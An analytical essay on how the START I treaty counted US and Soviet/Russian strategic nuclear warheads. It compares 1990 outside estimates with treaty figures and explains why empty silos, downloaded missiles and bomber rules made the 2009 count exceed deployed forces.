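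Mobility makes a missile hard to count and hard to destroy, and an owner whose missiles are hard to destroy has less reason to fire first. Norris and Cochran called the American position "schizophrenic" because the United States wanted its own missiles to be invulnerable and Soviet missiles to stay where it could target them.

### The forces in 2009

By January 2009 Russia was far below all these limits. It had 195 attributed warheads on mobile missiles and 2,302 tons of missile throw-weight, compared with 1,717 tons for the United States. It had 104 SS-18s, 50 fewer than the treaty allowed. START II would have banned them, but it never took effect. New START later dropped the separate limit on heavy missiles.

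Russia still relied heavily on its remaining SS-18s. They accounted for 1,040 of its 2,005 attributed land-based warheads, or 52 percent, and 915 of its 1,731 tons of land-based throw-weight. Norris and Cochran estimated that SS-18s carried 48 percent of Soviet land-based warheads in mid-1990, so the share had risen slightly even though the SS-18 force had shrunk by two thirds. The remaining missiles were in only 104 silos, and an attacker using two warheads per silo would have needed 208 to threaten them all.

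## Estimates in 1990 and 1991 of the arsenals the treaty would allow

Under the treaty's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. Outside analysts tried to estimate how many weapons each side really had and how many it could keep under a ceiling of 6,000 warheads counted under the treaty's rules. Their estimates of the US arsenal after the reductions ranged from about 8,600 to 10,500 weapons.

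### The forces at the start

Norris and Cochran estimated the forces of mid-1990 for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC). The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses spending for the US Congress, made its own estimates. Its director, Robert Reischauer (1991), presented one to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee two months after the signing.

The treaty figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*. Reischauer gave a total and the load of each weapon system. The breakdown comes from multiplying those loads by the number of launchers and aircraft.

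| | Treaty count, September 1990 | Norris and Cochran, mid-1990 | Reischauer, early 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | 2,450 | 2,450 | 2,450 |
| US submarine missiles | 5,760 | 5,024 | 5,248 |
| US bombers | 2,353 | 4,500 | 5,152 |
| **US total** | **10,563** | **11,974** | **12,850** |
| Soviet land-based missiles | 6,612 | 6,450 | no estimate |
| Soviet submarine missiles | 2,804 | 3,642 | no estimate |
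| Soviet bombers | 855 | 1,228 | no estimate |
| **Soviet total** | **10,271** | **11,320** | **no estimate** |

Norris and Cochran's American total is 1,411 higher than the treaty's because they found 2,147 more weapons on bombers than the treaty counted, and 736 fewer on submarines.

Most of the submarine difference comes from the new Trident II missile. The treaty counted 96 launch tubes for it, enough for four submarines, while Norris and Cochran listed one submarine with 24 tubes. The treaty's count probably included submarines that were in the water but not yet in service. So even in 1990, the treaty seems to have overcounted some American missiles. The total does not show this because the treaty undercounted bomber weapons by much more.

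#### Two ways to count bomber weapons

Norris and Cochran estimated that the United States had 1,600 air-launched cruise missiles, 1,100 short-range missiles and 1,800 bombs for immediate use by its bombers. The first two numbers are close to the 1,584 and 1,061 that The Washington Post reported in April 1990. The estimate for bombs was less certain, because Norris and Cochran wrote that the number deployed was difficult to gauge and would remain so after the treaty.

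Reischauer's figures instead count the places for weapons on the aircraft:

- 97 B-1s × 24 = 2,328
- 95 B-52Hs × 20 = 1,900
- 77 B-52Gs × 12 = 924

This gives 5,152 places, 652 more than the weapons in the NRDC estimate. Norris and Cochran also included 48 FB-111As, a smaller bomber that does not appear in the treaty data.

Neither method is clearly better. A count of weapons depends on secret stockpile figures, and a count of places assumes that every bomber would fly with a full load. The Post reported that the Air Force had only a limited ability to refuel very heavy bombers on the way to Soviet targets, so full loads may have been unrealistic. But a count of places also leaves out reserve weapons, which are kept for a second wave of attacks. US officials told the newspaper that these typically amounted to another 10 to 15 percent of the weapons deployed.

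*Budgetary and Military Effects of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) Treaty*, a Budget Office memorandum from February 1990, had used a third definition. It gave 11,800 American and 11,000 Soviet "on-line" warheads, leaving out those whose missiles or aircraft were in maintenance or overhaul. The rise from 11,800 to about 12,900 in the Budget Office's figures therefore does not show that the American arsenal grew.

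#### The Soviet difference

The NRDC's Soviet total is 1,049 warheads higher than the treaty's, mostly because of one missile, the SS-N-18. Norris and Cochran counted the 224 SS-N-18s at their old number of seven warheads each, or 1,568 in all, while the treaty counted three each, or 672. This accounts for 896 of the difference. The treaty's figure was probably closer to the truth, since according to Gorbachev most of these missiles already carried three.

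Other differences partly cancel out. Norris and Cochran counted 373 more weapons on Soviet bombers, but 310 fewer warheads on the SS-24 and 118 fewer on the SS-25, both of which the Soviet Union was still deploying. They also counted only one warhead on each of 210 SS-11s, much as the treaty did, although they listed those missiles with three. Their total was therefore not purely a count of physical warheads.

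The Soviet undercount was small in 1990. The Soviet Union had only 162 bombers, and Norris and Cochran assumed that its main cruise-missile bomber, the Bear H, carried eight missiles, the same number the treaty counted.

### The forces under the treaty

To project the American arsenal after the reductions, an analyst had to choose a force that met the limits and then decide how many weapons it would really carry. The Air Force magazine chart by Mehuron from October 1992 provides a third projection alongside those of the NRDC and the Budget Office:

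| US force after the reductions | Warheads on missiles | Weapons on bombers | Real total | Treaty count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norris and Cochran, May 1990 | 4,824 | 4,098 | 8,922 | 5,907 |
| Reischauer, September 1991 | 4,877 | 5,578 | 10,455 | 5,999 |
| Mehuron, October 1992 | 4,856 | 3,700 | 8,556 | 5,901 |

(The treaty count in the last row follows from applying the rules to the forces in the chart.)

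The three projections differ by only 53 warheads on missiles but by 1,878 weapons on bombers. The treaty limited missile warheads closely, so analysts had little room to disagree about them. For bombers, they had to guess how many aircraft the United States would buy and how many weapons each would carry.

Most of the gap of 1,533 between the first two projections comes from different guesses about bombers. Reischauer put 24 weapons on each B-1 where Norris and Cochran put 16, which adds 776. He also assumed 75 B-2s instead of 36, at 18 weapons each, which adds 702. The missiles and a small rounding difference account for the other 55. The extra bomber weapons raised the treaty count by only 39, one for each additional B-2.

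For the Soviet Union, Norris and Cochran projected 6,888 real warheads, which the treaty would have counted as 5,983. They worked from a draft under which existing Soviet bombers could carry at most 12 cruise missiles each. The final treaty allowed 16, and counted each newer Blackjack bomber as eight warheads instead of ten. If the same aircraft were fully loaded under the final rules, the real total would be about 7,120.

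The treaty's equal ceilings would therefore have left the two countries with arsenals of different sizes. In the NRDC projections, the United States has about 2,000 more real warheads than the Soviet Union because it has more bombers and loads them more heavily. In 1990, the Congressional Budget Office projected a smaller difference, with about 8,900 on-line warheads for the United States and 7,700 for the Soviet Union, which it considered rough parity.

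The 1990 memorandum also assumed that the treaty would leave out up to 72 launch tubes on American submarines in overhaul, as the US Navy wanted. Those tubes would have held another 576 uncounted warheads if filled with Trident II missiles. The official summary of the finished treaty, *START* (1991), lists exemptions for certain bombers and test launchers but none for submarines in overhaul.

### A force at exactly 6,000

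A simple example shows how far the real total could exceed the ceiling. Suppose the United States used its whole allowance of 4,900 missile warheads and filled the remaining 1,100 with bombers:

| | Treaty count | Weapons carried |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, all fully loaded | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 95 cruise-missile bombers with 20 weapons each | 950 | 1,900 |
| 150 other bombers with 16 weapons each | 150 | 2,400 |
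| **Total** | **6,000** | **9,200** |

This example illustrates capacity and is not a forecast or an American plan. It fits within the limit on delivery vehicles because 245 bombers leave room for 1,355 missiles. The bombers carry 4,300 weapons but count as 1,100, so the treaty total leaves out 3,200 of them.

The total depends heavily on how many weapons each bomber carries. With 24 weapons on each of the 150 other bombers, the real total would be 10,400. If the United States had only about 1,600 cruise missiles to share among the first 95 bombers, the total in the table would fall to 8,900. In 1996, Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly wrote that the rules could allow the United States up to 9,000 actual weapons. Reischauer told the senators that a treaty with a nominal limit of 6,000 "would actually permit" more than 10,000.

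### How large was the cut?

Reagan and Gorbachev adopted the principle of 50 percent reductions at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Norris and Cochran complained that officials and many journalists still described the treaty this way in 1990, although the negotiators had whittled the principle down. The published estimates imply very different cuts:

| What the percentage measures | United States | Soviet Union |
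|---|---|---|
| The slogan | 50 | 50 |
| Attributed warheads (Federation of American Scientists) | 43 | 42 |
| Real warheads (Norris and Cochran) | about 25 | about 35 |
| On-line warheads (Congressional Budget Office, 1990) | 25 | 30 |
| Real warheads (Mehuron) | 32 | no estimate |
| Real warheads (Reischauer) | 19 | no estimate |

The Soviet figure of 35 percent is lower than Norris and Cochran's tables imply. The tables show a fall from 11,320 warheads to 6,888, which is 39 percent. The fall is 34 percent if the SS-N-18s had only three warheads each from the start.

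In *On To START II—NOW!*, Feiveson and von Hippel (1990) gave another independent estimate in the same range. They expected the American force to fall from about 13,000 warheads to between 9,000 and 10,000, a cut of 23 to 31 percent, and the Soviet force from about 11,000 to between 6,000 and 7,000, a cut of 36 to 45 percent.

The slogan of a 50 percent cut was true of some Soviet weapons, since the treaty halved the number of SS-18s and cut Soviet missile warheads by about half. For the whole American arsenal, the only obvious way to get 50 percent is to compare 11,974 real warheads with 6,000 attributed ones, but the 6,000 leaves out most of the bomber weapons that the 11,974 includes.

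The US government acknowledged the difference. In a fact sheet issued on the day of the signing, the White House (1991) reported cuts in "accountable" warheads of 43 percent for the United States and 41 percent for the Soviet Union (more exactly, 41.6). The first paragraph also put the new levels at "approximately 30 percent below currently deployed forces". Elsewhere, the White House noted that the real number of bomber weapons might be higher than the count. The 30 percent matches Norris and Cochran's estimate that the two arsenals together would fall from 23,300 to 16,000 warheads. By July 1991 the critics and the government largely agreed on the size of the real cut.

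#### What would have happened anyway

The treaty accounted for only part of even the real cut in United States warheads, because the government had already planned to shrink its forces. Reischauer estimated that existing plans would lower the total from 12,850 to 11,534 without the treaty. Complying with START would lower it to 10,455, a further cut of 1,079 warheads, or about 8 percent of the original 12,850.

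All 1,079 warheads removed came from Minuteman IIIs. In his projection, the treaty led the United States to retire 149 of its 500 Minuteman IIIs and leave 316 of the others with one warhead each. He projected the same numbers of bombers and bomber weapons with or without the treaty.

Norris and Cochran had reached a similar conclusion by looking at the age of the weapons. The Poseidon submarines dated from the 1960s, and the Navy had told Congress it would have to retire them with or without a treaty. The Minuteman II and the B-52G were also near the end of their service. Norris and Cochran called the treaty "arms control without pain or sacrifice", although they acknowledged the Soviet Union would have to give up more weapons, and newer ones.

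Governments make their plans with negotiations in mind, which is a problem for this argument. As Reischauer pointed out, progress in the talks may have allowed the administration to propose cuts before the treaty was finished. Its January 1990 plan had included 132 B-2s and at least 23 Trident submarines, compared with 75 and 18 in the plan he used as his baseline. Complying with the treaty saved almost $7 billion a year relative to the older plan, but at most a few hundred million relative to the newer one. Tight budgets could also explain the change, and the figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

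### The defence of the smaller cut

The administration responded that a single total was the wrong measure. In a statement on the day of the signing, the White House press secretary, Marlin Fitzwater (1991), said that the treaty concentrated its reductions on the most threatening weapons and encouraged both sides to rely more on bombers. The treaty discounted the slow weapons, which officials considered the least useful for a surprise attack.

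The projections bear out the first part of this claim:

| Change after the reductions | Missile warheads | Bomber weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States (Norris and Cochran) | −35% | −9% |
| United States (Reischauer) | −37% | +8% |
| Soviet Union (Norris and Cochran) | −51% | +62% |

Missile warheads fall by a third to a half in every case. The overall cut of 19 or 25 percent therefore understates the treaty's value to someone who worries mainly about a sudden missile attack.

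It is less certain that the remaining forces would have been safer. The Budget Office's 1990 memorandum estimated how many American warheads would survive a Soviet attack that came with warning. If the United States bought all the new weapons it wanted, the number of surviving warheads would fall by 11 percent, while the on-line total would fall by 25 percent. If it bought almost nothing new, the number of surviving warheads would fall by 32 percent, a larger drop than in the total. The counting rules permitted both forces, so the treaty allowed a more survivable arsenal but did not ensure one.

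The discount also suited the United States for reasons that had little to do with stability. Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that one aim behind the treaty was to protect the American advantage in bomber weapons. Feiveson and von Hippel cite General John Chain, who led the Air Force's Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers. He told a Senate committee that he would testify against the treaty unless Congress committed to paying for 75 B-2s, because he wanted their uncounted weapons to cover targets in the American war plan. His position shows that military planners valued these weapons as additions to the force, though it does not refute the argument about slow bombers.

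### Secret loads and unbuilt forces

None of these estimates can establish how many weapons the bombers really carried, because the loads were secret. The B-1 had 16 weapons in some estimates and 24 in others. For the B-2, which had not yet entered service, Feiveson and von Hippel assumed 16, Norris and Cochran 18 and The Washington Post 20. The close agreement on about 12,000 to 13,000 American warheads in 1990 is only partly reassuring, because much of it comes from the missiles, for which everyone used nearly the same numbers.

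Another weakness of the projections was that they described forces the United States never built. Reischauer's included the 75 B-2s, along with 500 small single-warhead missiles that he noted the administration had not yet committed to deploying. Mehuron's chart a year later had no small missiles and only 20 B-2s. Taking 55 B-2s out of Reischauer's force lowers the real total by 990 weapons, from 10,455 to 9,465, but lowers the treaty count by just 55, from 5,999 to 5,944.

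## Why the count exceeded the real arsenals by 2009

START I's count of American warheads was well over a thousand below outside analysts' estimates in 1990, but about 3,400 too high by January 2009. The treaty total that month was 5,576, according to State Department data, while the U.S. government counted about 2,200 warheads as "operationally deployed", roughly meaning warheads on missiles ready for use and weapons kept at bomber bases.

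The attributed total had fallen by 47 percent since September 1990. If Norris and Cochran's estimate of 11,974 weapons for 1990 is about right, the real force had fallen by about 82 percent. The treaty's figures now greatly understated the American reductions.

### The launcher rule

START I counted an empty silo in full, even after a crew had removed the launch equipment and sealed the lid, because it treated every deployed launcher as holding a missile. Under the definitions in the US State Department text, every silo was "deployed" except those for tests, training and space launches.

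A launcher normally left the count only when its owner eliminated it by the methods in the treaty's protocol. Article VII, reprinted in MCIS/CNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2010), is much less strict about the missiles themselves, allowing each side to destroy its silo-based and submarine missiles in any way that prevented their reuse. Presumably the rules differed because satellites could watch the demolition of a silo but could not see a missile inside a building.

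According to the US government's commentary, published by the Federation of American Scientists, the launcher rule stopped either side from excluding launchers it claimed were empty. Suppose a country has 100 silos for ten-warhead missiles and announces that 40 are empty. If the other side accepts this, the total falls from 1,000 warheads to 600. To check the claim, inspectors would have to look into all 40, and they would learn only that the silos were empty that day, since crews could put the missiles back after the inspectors left. Under the launcher rule, the total stays at 1,000 until the country destroys silos, so nobody has to check whether they are empty.

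The disadvantage is that the total becomes too high when a country empties silos without destroying them. If the 40 silos really are empty, the treaty total includes 400 warheads that are not in them.

Converting a launcher or bomber did not always lower the count. The Congressional Research Service notes that a missile launcher still counted with its full number of warheads after its owner converted it to another purpose. It says the same of bombers converted to conventional weapons, but this is wrong for bombers that had completed the treaty's conversion procedure, because the definition of a deployed heavy bomber excludes aircraft equipped only for non-nuclear weapons. Bombers that the Air Force had only assigned to conventional missions still counted.

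#### Ukraine and the retired American missiles

Ukraine was the extreme case. By January 2000 it had sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia, but the treaty still attributed 526 to it. The Arms Control Association's breakdown of that figure corresponds to these launchers and bombers:

- 27 silos for SS-24 missiles × 10 = 270
- 17 Bear bombers × 8 = 136
- 15 Blackjack bombers × 8 = 120

Ukraine actually had no warheads, but it could lower its total under the treaty only by getting rid of its silos and aircraft. By January 2009 it had none left in the count. In the meantime, Russia could have put the warheads from Ukraine on its own missiles, where they would have been counted a second time.

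The American data for January 2000 contain smaller overcounts. They still attribute 320 warheads to the Poseidon, a submarine missile the Navy had already retired. They also attribute 1,908 to the Minuteman III, up from 1,500 in 1990. At three warheads per silo, that makes 636 silos, although American plans since 1994 had called for at most 500 of these missiles. The extra silos were probably empty and waiting for demolition.

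### The American count in January 2009

The official total has three parts:

- land-based missiles: 550 silos, 1,250 warheads
- submarine missiles: 432 tubes, 3,264 warheads
- bombers: 216 aircraft, 1,062 warheads

The bomber figure combines 94 B-52s equipped for air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs), at ten warheads each, with 122 other bombers at one each.

The number of warheads actually deployed is also known quite well. *United States Reaches Moscow Treaty Warhead Limit Early* (Kristensen 2009) reported in February that the United States had 2,200, a figure Kristensen and Robert Norris had obtained from the government. After the State Department published a new figure, *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (Kristensen 2009) gave more exact numbers of 2,203 on 5 February and 2,126 in May. By the end of the year the official figure was 1,968, according to the Arms Control Association's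 *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels*.

The government did not publish how these warheads were divided among missiles and bombers. Norris and Kristensen (2009), in *U.S. nuclear forces, 2009*, estimated the division:

| | Treaty count (official) | Deployed (estimated) | Overcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 1,250 | 550 | 700 |
| Submarine missiles | 3,264 | 1,152 | 2,112 |
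| Bombers | 1,062 | 500 | 562 |
| **Total** | **5,576** | **2,202** | **3,374** |

The total overcount is therefore more certain than its three parts. If the estimate for submarines is too low, for example, the estimates for land-based missiles and bombers must together be too high by about the same amount.

People easily confused these counts. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (July 2009) reported to Congress that the number of deployed warheads had fallen to "less than 6,000 warheads today" and would fall to 2,200 by 2012. The first number is the START count, while the second uses the government's own definition. A reader would have expected a cut of more than half over the next three years, although by that definition the force was already below 2,200. Kristensen found the opposite mistake in an Associated Press report, which put the whole American stockpile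 at about 2,300 warheads. He and Norris estimated it at 5,200.

#### Land-based missiles

The Air Force had 450 Minuteman IIIs in January 2009, but the treaty counted 550 missiles. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, the other 100 were empty silos. Fifty at Malmstrom in Montana had held Minuteman IIIs until 2008, and 50 at F.E. Warren in Wyoming had held ten-warhead Peacekeepers until 2005.

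The published totals do not show how many warheads the treaty attributed to each empty silo. The most likely numbers are three at Malmstrom and one at F.E. Warren. All Minuteman IIIs at a base had to have the same attributed number, and Norris and Kristensen mention a missile with three reentry vehicles that the Air Force took from Malmstrom for a test in August 2008. The evidence for F.E. Warren comes from a dispute with Russia over its silos, described below. With these numbers, the 700 divides as follows:

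- empty silos: 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200
- lighter loads on the other 450 missiles: 1,050 − 550 = 500

The figure of 550 deployed warheads may be slightly too high. Norris and Kristensen write that the Air Force had nearly finished reducing the force to 500 warheads, with two on about 50 missiles and one on each of the rest. Kristensen gives a figure of about 520 in his February article. The overcount on land-based missiles was therefore between 700 and 750 warheads.

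#### Submarine missiles

Submarines account for 63 percent of the whole overcount, for three reasons:

- 96 tubes on four submarines converted to carry conventional cruise missiles: 96 × 6 = 576
- 48 tubes on two submarines in overhaul: 48 × 8 = 384
- 288 Trident IIs carrying about four warheads each: 288 × (8 − 4) = 1,152

The official table lists the 96 tubes under Trident I, a missile that no American submarine still carried. They must be the tubes on the four converted submarines, which had 24 each, and the Union of Concerned Scientists confirms that those tubes still counted. Each tube counted as six warheads instead of eight because of the credit for downloading the Trident I.

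The submarines in overhaul are a less clear case of overcounting. They had no missiles ready to fire, but they would return to service, and Norris and Kristensen estimate that the United States kept 288 warheads in reserve for them.

The average of four warheads per Trident II is an estimate, but it cannot be far wrong. An average of five would put 1,440 warheads on the submarines. That would leave only 763 of the official total of 2,203 for the land-based missiles and bombers together, compared with the 1,050 Norris and Kristensen estimated.

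#### Bombers

The bomber rule had left out thousands of weapons in 1990. By 2009 it counted more weapons than the bombers had assigned to them, although the rule itself had not changed:

| Aircraft | Treaty count | Deployed weapons (estimated) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-52s equipped for ALCMs | 940 | 350 | +590 |
| Other B-52s | 47 | 0 | +47 |
| B-1 | 56 | 0 | +56 |
| B-2 | 19 | 150 | −131 |
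| **Total** | **1,062** | **500** | **+562** |

(The estimates list all the cruise missiles under the B-52 and all the bombs under the B-2, although a B-52 could carry bombs too.)

START I counted a B-52 with up to 20 cruise missiles as ten warheads. This rule was originally a discount, but by 2009 it overcounted the real weapons, because the Air Force kept fewer than four deployed cruise missiles for each of these aircraft. The treaty still undercounted the B-2, by almost eight to one. The B-1 no longer had any nuclear weapons assigned to it.

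Whether this was really an overcount depends on what one counts. Norris and Kristensen list 44 B-52s and 16 B-2s as operational aircraft, leaving out those for training, testing and backup. With 20 cruise missiles on each B-52 and 16 bombs on each B-2, they could have carried:

44 × 20 + 16 × 16 = 1,136 weapons

The operational bombers could carry slightly more than the 1,062 warheads the treaty counted, but that count was about twice the number they had ready. The Air Force had more weapons in storage.

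#### Empty launchers and light loads

The parts can also be grouped by cause:

| Cause | Warheads | Share of the overcount |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles with fewer warheads than their attributed number | 1,652 | 49% |
| Empty silos, converted submarines and submarines in overhaul | 1,160 | 34% |
| Bombers | 562 | 17% |
| **Total** | **3,374** | **100%** |

Light loads were the larger cause of the difference. Empty launchers, the most obvious flaw in the count, explain only about a third of it. If the United States had eliminated every empty silo and all four converted submarines, the treaty count would still have been 4,800 warheads, more than twice the number deployed.

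### Whether the extra warheads measured a reserve

The Union of Concerned Scientists defends the high count, saying it was meant to reflect "upload potential", the warheads a country could add fairly quickly by filling its missiles and empty launchers. On this view, the figure of 5,576 measured how large the deployed force could become rather than its size at the time.

This is a good defence of part of the overcount. The Trident IIs had room for at least 1,152 more warheads and the Minuteman IIIs for about 500 more. Norris and Kristensen expected the Air Force to keep hundreds of Minuteman III warheads in reserve. A Russian planner who looked only at the deployed total would have missed both the spare room and the reserve.

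The defence is weaker for the empty launchers. The Air Force could not simply have put new missiles in the Peacekeeper silos, because it had removed the equipment needed to fire them. According to the Arms Control Association's *US ICBM Cuts Completed* (2008), it sent the components of the Malmstrom missiles to a base in Utah for possible use as spares or in flight tests, and their warheads were due to be dismantled. The four converted submarines now had a different job. Together these launchers counted as 776 warheads, and putting missiles back into them would have been a large and visible project.

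The United States also did not have enough warheads to match the treaty's count. Norris and Kristensen estimated that in January 2009 it had 2,200 deployed strategic warheads and about 2,500 of all kinds in reserve, or about 4,700 in total. The treaty's count was almost 900 higher. It even exceeded the official 2009 stockpile of 5,113 warheads, which included short-range weapons and those in storage. The United States could have armed its launchers to the level the treaty attributed to them only by bringing back retired warheads, more than 4,000 of which were waiting for dismantlement.

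#### Why the silos stayed

The United States could have removed the empty silos from the count by destroying them, but it kept both groups sealed and unused for years. SpaceWar reported that Stephen Rademaker, a State Department official, told a United Nations committee in 2005 that the empty Peacekeeper silos would remain in the START count and open to inspection. In the same speech, he presented the missiles' retirement as a reduction under the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which did not count empty silos.

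The United States began eliminating the Peacekeeper silos only in August 2013, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Peacekeeper silos to be eliminated* (2013). By then START I had expired, and the work was done under New START. Exchange Monitor reported in 2014 that a contractor's work on 50 silos had cost $6 million, or $120,000 each. Workers filled the silos with earth and gravel and buried the doors, and Russia then had 60 days to check the result.

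Destroying silos under START I's procedures may have cost more, but if the price was close to this, money was probably not the main obstacle. The United States was within the treaty's limits even with the empty silos counted, so it did not need to destroy them to comply.

### Fifty silos that changed type on paper

Between January and July 2009, the American total rose from 5,576 attributed warheads to 5,916, while the number of delivery vehicles fell from 1,198 to 1,188. The total rose because the United States had changed the declared type of 50 empty silos, not because it had deployed more weapons.

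According to a leaked U.S. State Department cable, *JCIC-XXXIV Guidance-002* (2009), the United States notified the other parties on 15 August 2008 that it had converted the 50 Peacekeeper silos at F.E. Warren into Minuteman III silos. The cable describes the decision as "purely for accounting purposes", since the United States did not intend to put Minuteman IIIs in them. The silos still counted toward the total, but at the Minuteman III's lower number of warheads.

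Russia objected within three weeks. The treaty required notice 30 days before a conversion began, another notice within five days of its start, and a third before a new missile went in. The United States had sent none of these and replied that it had made no physical conversion to announce. In September, Russian inspectors looked into one of the silos and found the Peacekeeper's launch canister still inside. A senior official at the base told them that nobody had modified the silos. A Russian delegate called the change a "virtual declaration" and a violation of the treaty.

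The United States argued that a converted silo had to be unable to launch its old missile, and that these silos were. The Air Force had removed the gas generators that pushed the missile from its canister, along with the launch computers and other equipment. But under Article III in the U.S. State Department's treaty text, a converted silo also takes on its new type when a different missile or a training model of one is first installed, or when the owner reinstalls the silo door, whichever comes first. Nothing in the cable indicates that either had happened, so Russia seems to have had the better case. On 4 June 2009 the United States withdrew its notification, and in July the silos counted as Peacekeeper silos again.

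#### Working out the change

The rise of 340 warheads has two parts. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives 206 bombers for mid-2009, ten fewer than in January, which matches the fall in delivery vehicles. The ten were probably B-1s, because the Air Force had been converting its 67 B-1s to conventional weapons since November 2007. At one warhead each, they lowered the total by 10, so the silos must have raised it by 350:

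5,576 − 10 + 350 = 5,916

The increase was seven warheads per silo, so the count for each silo could have gone from three to ten or from one to eight. An increase from one to eight fits the other evidence better, although ten was the Peacekeeper's original number. The Congressional Research Service gives 1,200 warheads for the Minuteman III force in July 2009, apparently the treaty's number for the 500 silos that had always held that missile. Subtracting those from the January total of 1,250 would leave 50 warheads for the 50 relabelled silos, or one each.

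A count of eight would mean that the United States had taken credit for removing two warheads from every Peacekeeper, as it had with the Trident I. The treaty allowed the United States to download two missile types besides the Minuteman III.

The relabelling left the United States little room under the treaty's limits. In January it had 4,514 attributed warheads on missiles, 386 below the limit of 4,900. Another 350 brought the total to 4,864, only 36 below the limit. Its overall total in July was 84 below the limit of 6,000. Although the United States had deployed only about 2,100 warheads, it could not have added even five fully counted Trident II tubes without removing something else.

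#### The dispute over the B-1

Russia also challenged the conversion of the B-1s, arguing that a conversion had to be irreversible and that the converted aircraft could still carry nuclear weapons. In July 2008 its inspectors saw an attachment point for cruise missiles on a B-1 that was still in the nuclear category, and were surprised that it looked exactly like a modified one. The American delegation had instructions to reply that an aircraft could be "incapable of carrying" nuclear weapons even if they physically fit in its bomb bay. The Air Force still needed the bay for conventional bombs.

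Because of the launcher rule, the two governments did not have to argue about whether a silo or tube was empty. But the rule could not settle whether a launcher or bomber had changed enough to count differently, which was the issue in both of these disputes.

### Russia

Russia's treaty total was also too high, but by less. The treaty attributed 3,909 warheads to Russia in January 2009, and Kristensen estimated in February that the country had about 2,700 operational strategic warheads. On these figures, the treaty counted about 1.4 Russian warheads for every real one, compared with 2.5 for the United States.

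The Russian estimate is less certain, because Russia did not publish how many warheads it had deployed. Russia's treaty total for July 2009 was 3,897. Excluding launchers that could no longer carry weapons gives 2,683, and a stricter count of operational forces gives at most about 2,528. The Union of Concerned Scientists uses a similar figure, 2,504, based on estimates for 2010.

Much of the difference came from submarines. Russia was overhauling some and dismantling others, but all their launch tubes still counted. The total also included the 216 warheads attributed to the RSM-56, a submarine missile that Russia was still flight-testing, because its tubes counted even before the missiles were ready.

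Silo-based missiles taken out of service stayed in the count until their silos were eliminated, which added to the overcount. In the first half of 2009, Russia took nine SS-18s and two SS-19s out of service, which together had 9 × 10 + 2 × 6 = 102 attributed warheads. All 102 stayed in its treaty total because the silos had not yet been eliminated. The total fell by only 12, through the removal of three SS-25s and one silo-based Topol-M, counted as one warhead each, and one bomber counted as eight.

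The treaty may still have undercounted the warheads on Russian bombers. It attributed eight warheads to each of 77 aircraft, 616 in all, but allowed each aircraft to carry up to 16 long-range nuclear cruise missiles. If Russia had kept full loads for its larger-capacity Bears alone, the real number would have exceeded the treaty's, but Russia probably did not have that many missiles assigned to them.

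## How START II, the Moscow Treaty and New START changed the count

After START I, the United States and Russia signed three more treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, and each counted warheads differently. START II (1993) would have ended the discount for bombers. The Moscow Treaty (2002) limited warheads without defining them, and New START (2010) counted the warheads actually on each missile. Depending on which of these rules is used, the American force of January 2009 totals from about 1,760 to about 6,800 warheads.

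### START II: bombers at the load they were equipped for

START II would have limited each side to 3,500 warheads by January 2003, but it never took effect. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance*, Russia repudiated START II on 14 June 2002, the day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had banned nationwide missile defences.

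The U.S. Senate's *START II Article-by-Article Analysis* (1993), the official commentary, still describes a warhead as "a unit of account". The main change was in how many warheads each bomber counted as. Article IV of the *START II Treaty* attributes to each nuclear bomber the number of weapons for which it is "actually equipped". Bombs and short-range missiles count in full, as do long-range cruise missiles.

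The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* describes the bombers that the United States planned to keep under START II, which were 76 B-52s and 21 B-2s. The three treaties that set rules for bombers give very different totals for these 97 aircraft:

- START I: 76 × 10 + 21 × 1 = 781, if all the B-52s carried long-range cruise missiles
- START II: 1,276
- New START: 97

The negotiators argued at length about what "actually equipped" meant. The Russian delegation wanted to count each bomber's attachment points, the devices that hold its weapons, and work out the most weapons that would fit. The United States replied that its bombers had more attachment points than they would use on a real mission. It proposed counting every bomber at the largest number of weapons that any bomber of its type would carry in service. Russia accepted this after Secretary of State Lawrence Eagleburger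 promised in a letter that no American bomber would ever carry more than its declared number.

Each side therefore declared its own numbers, and the other side could check them against the aircraft. Each had to exhibit one bomber of every type within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force. Inspectors could later look into the weapons bays, including those of the B-2, which had been closed to them under START I. They were checking equipment, so they did not need to see any nuclear weapons.

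The rule could still produce a large overcount, because a bomber can be equipped to carry more weapons than are assigned to it. In January 2009 the United States had 94 B-52s equipped for cruise missiles. At 20 warheads each, they would have counted as 1,880 warheads, but the Air Force had about 350 cruise missiles deployed for them.

Each side could also exclude up to 100 bombers from the count by giving them a purely conventional role. These aircraft needed no physical conversion, but they had to be based apart from the nuclear bombers and look different from nuclear bombers of the same type. The United States planned to use this exemption for the B-1. Because START I would have stayed in force alongside START II, each exempted B-1 would still have counted as one warhead under START I, but as none under START II.

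#### Easier downloading

For missiles, START II kept START I's attributed numbers but made them much easier to lower:

| Rule on credited downloading | START I | START II |
|---|---|---|
| Total warheads credited | 1,250 | no fixed limit |
| Warheads credited on types other than the Minuteman III and SS-N-18 | 500 | no fixed limit |
| Most warheads removed from one missile | 4 | 4, or 5 on up to 105 land-based missiles of one type |
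| New platform for the remaining warheads | after removing more than two, or any from a Minuteman III | never required |

The official commentary gives the example of the United States cutting all 432 missiles on its 18 Trident submarines from eight warheads to four. That would have earned a credit of 432 × 4 = 1,728 warheads, more than the total credit START I allowed for all missiles. If the Navy kept the old platforms, each Trident II would have counted as four warheads under START II but still as eight under START I.

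To save money, the United States and Russia left START I's main physical safeguard against reloading out of START II. Article III of the new treaty only prohibited them from putting the warheads back. President Bush had opposed generous downloading in 1991 because he feared reloading, but less than two years later he signed START II, which made reloading easier.

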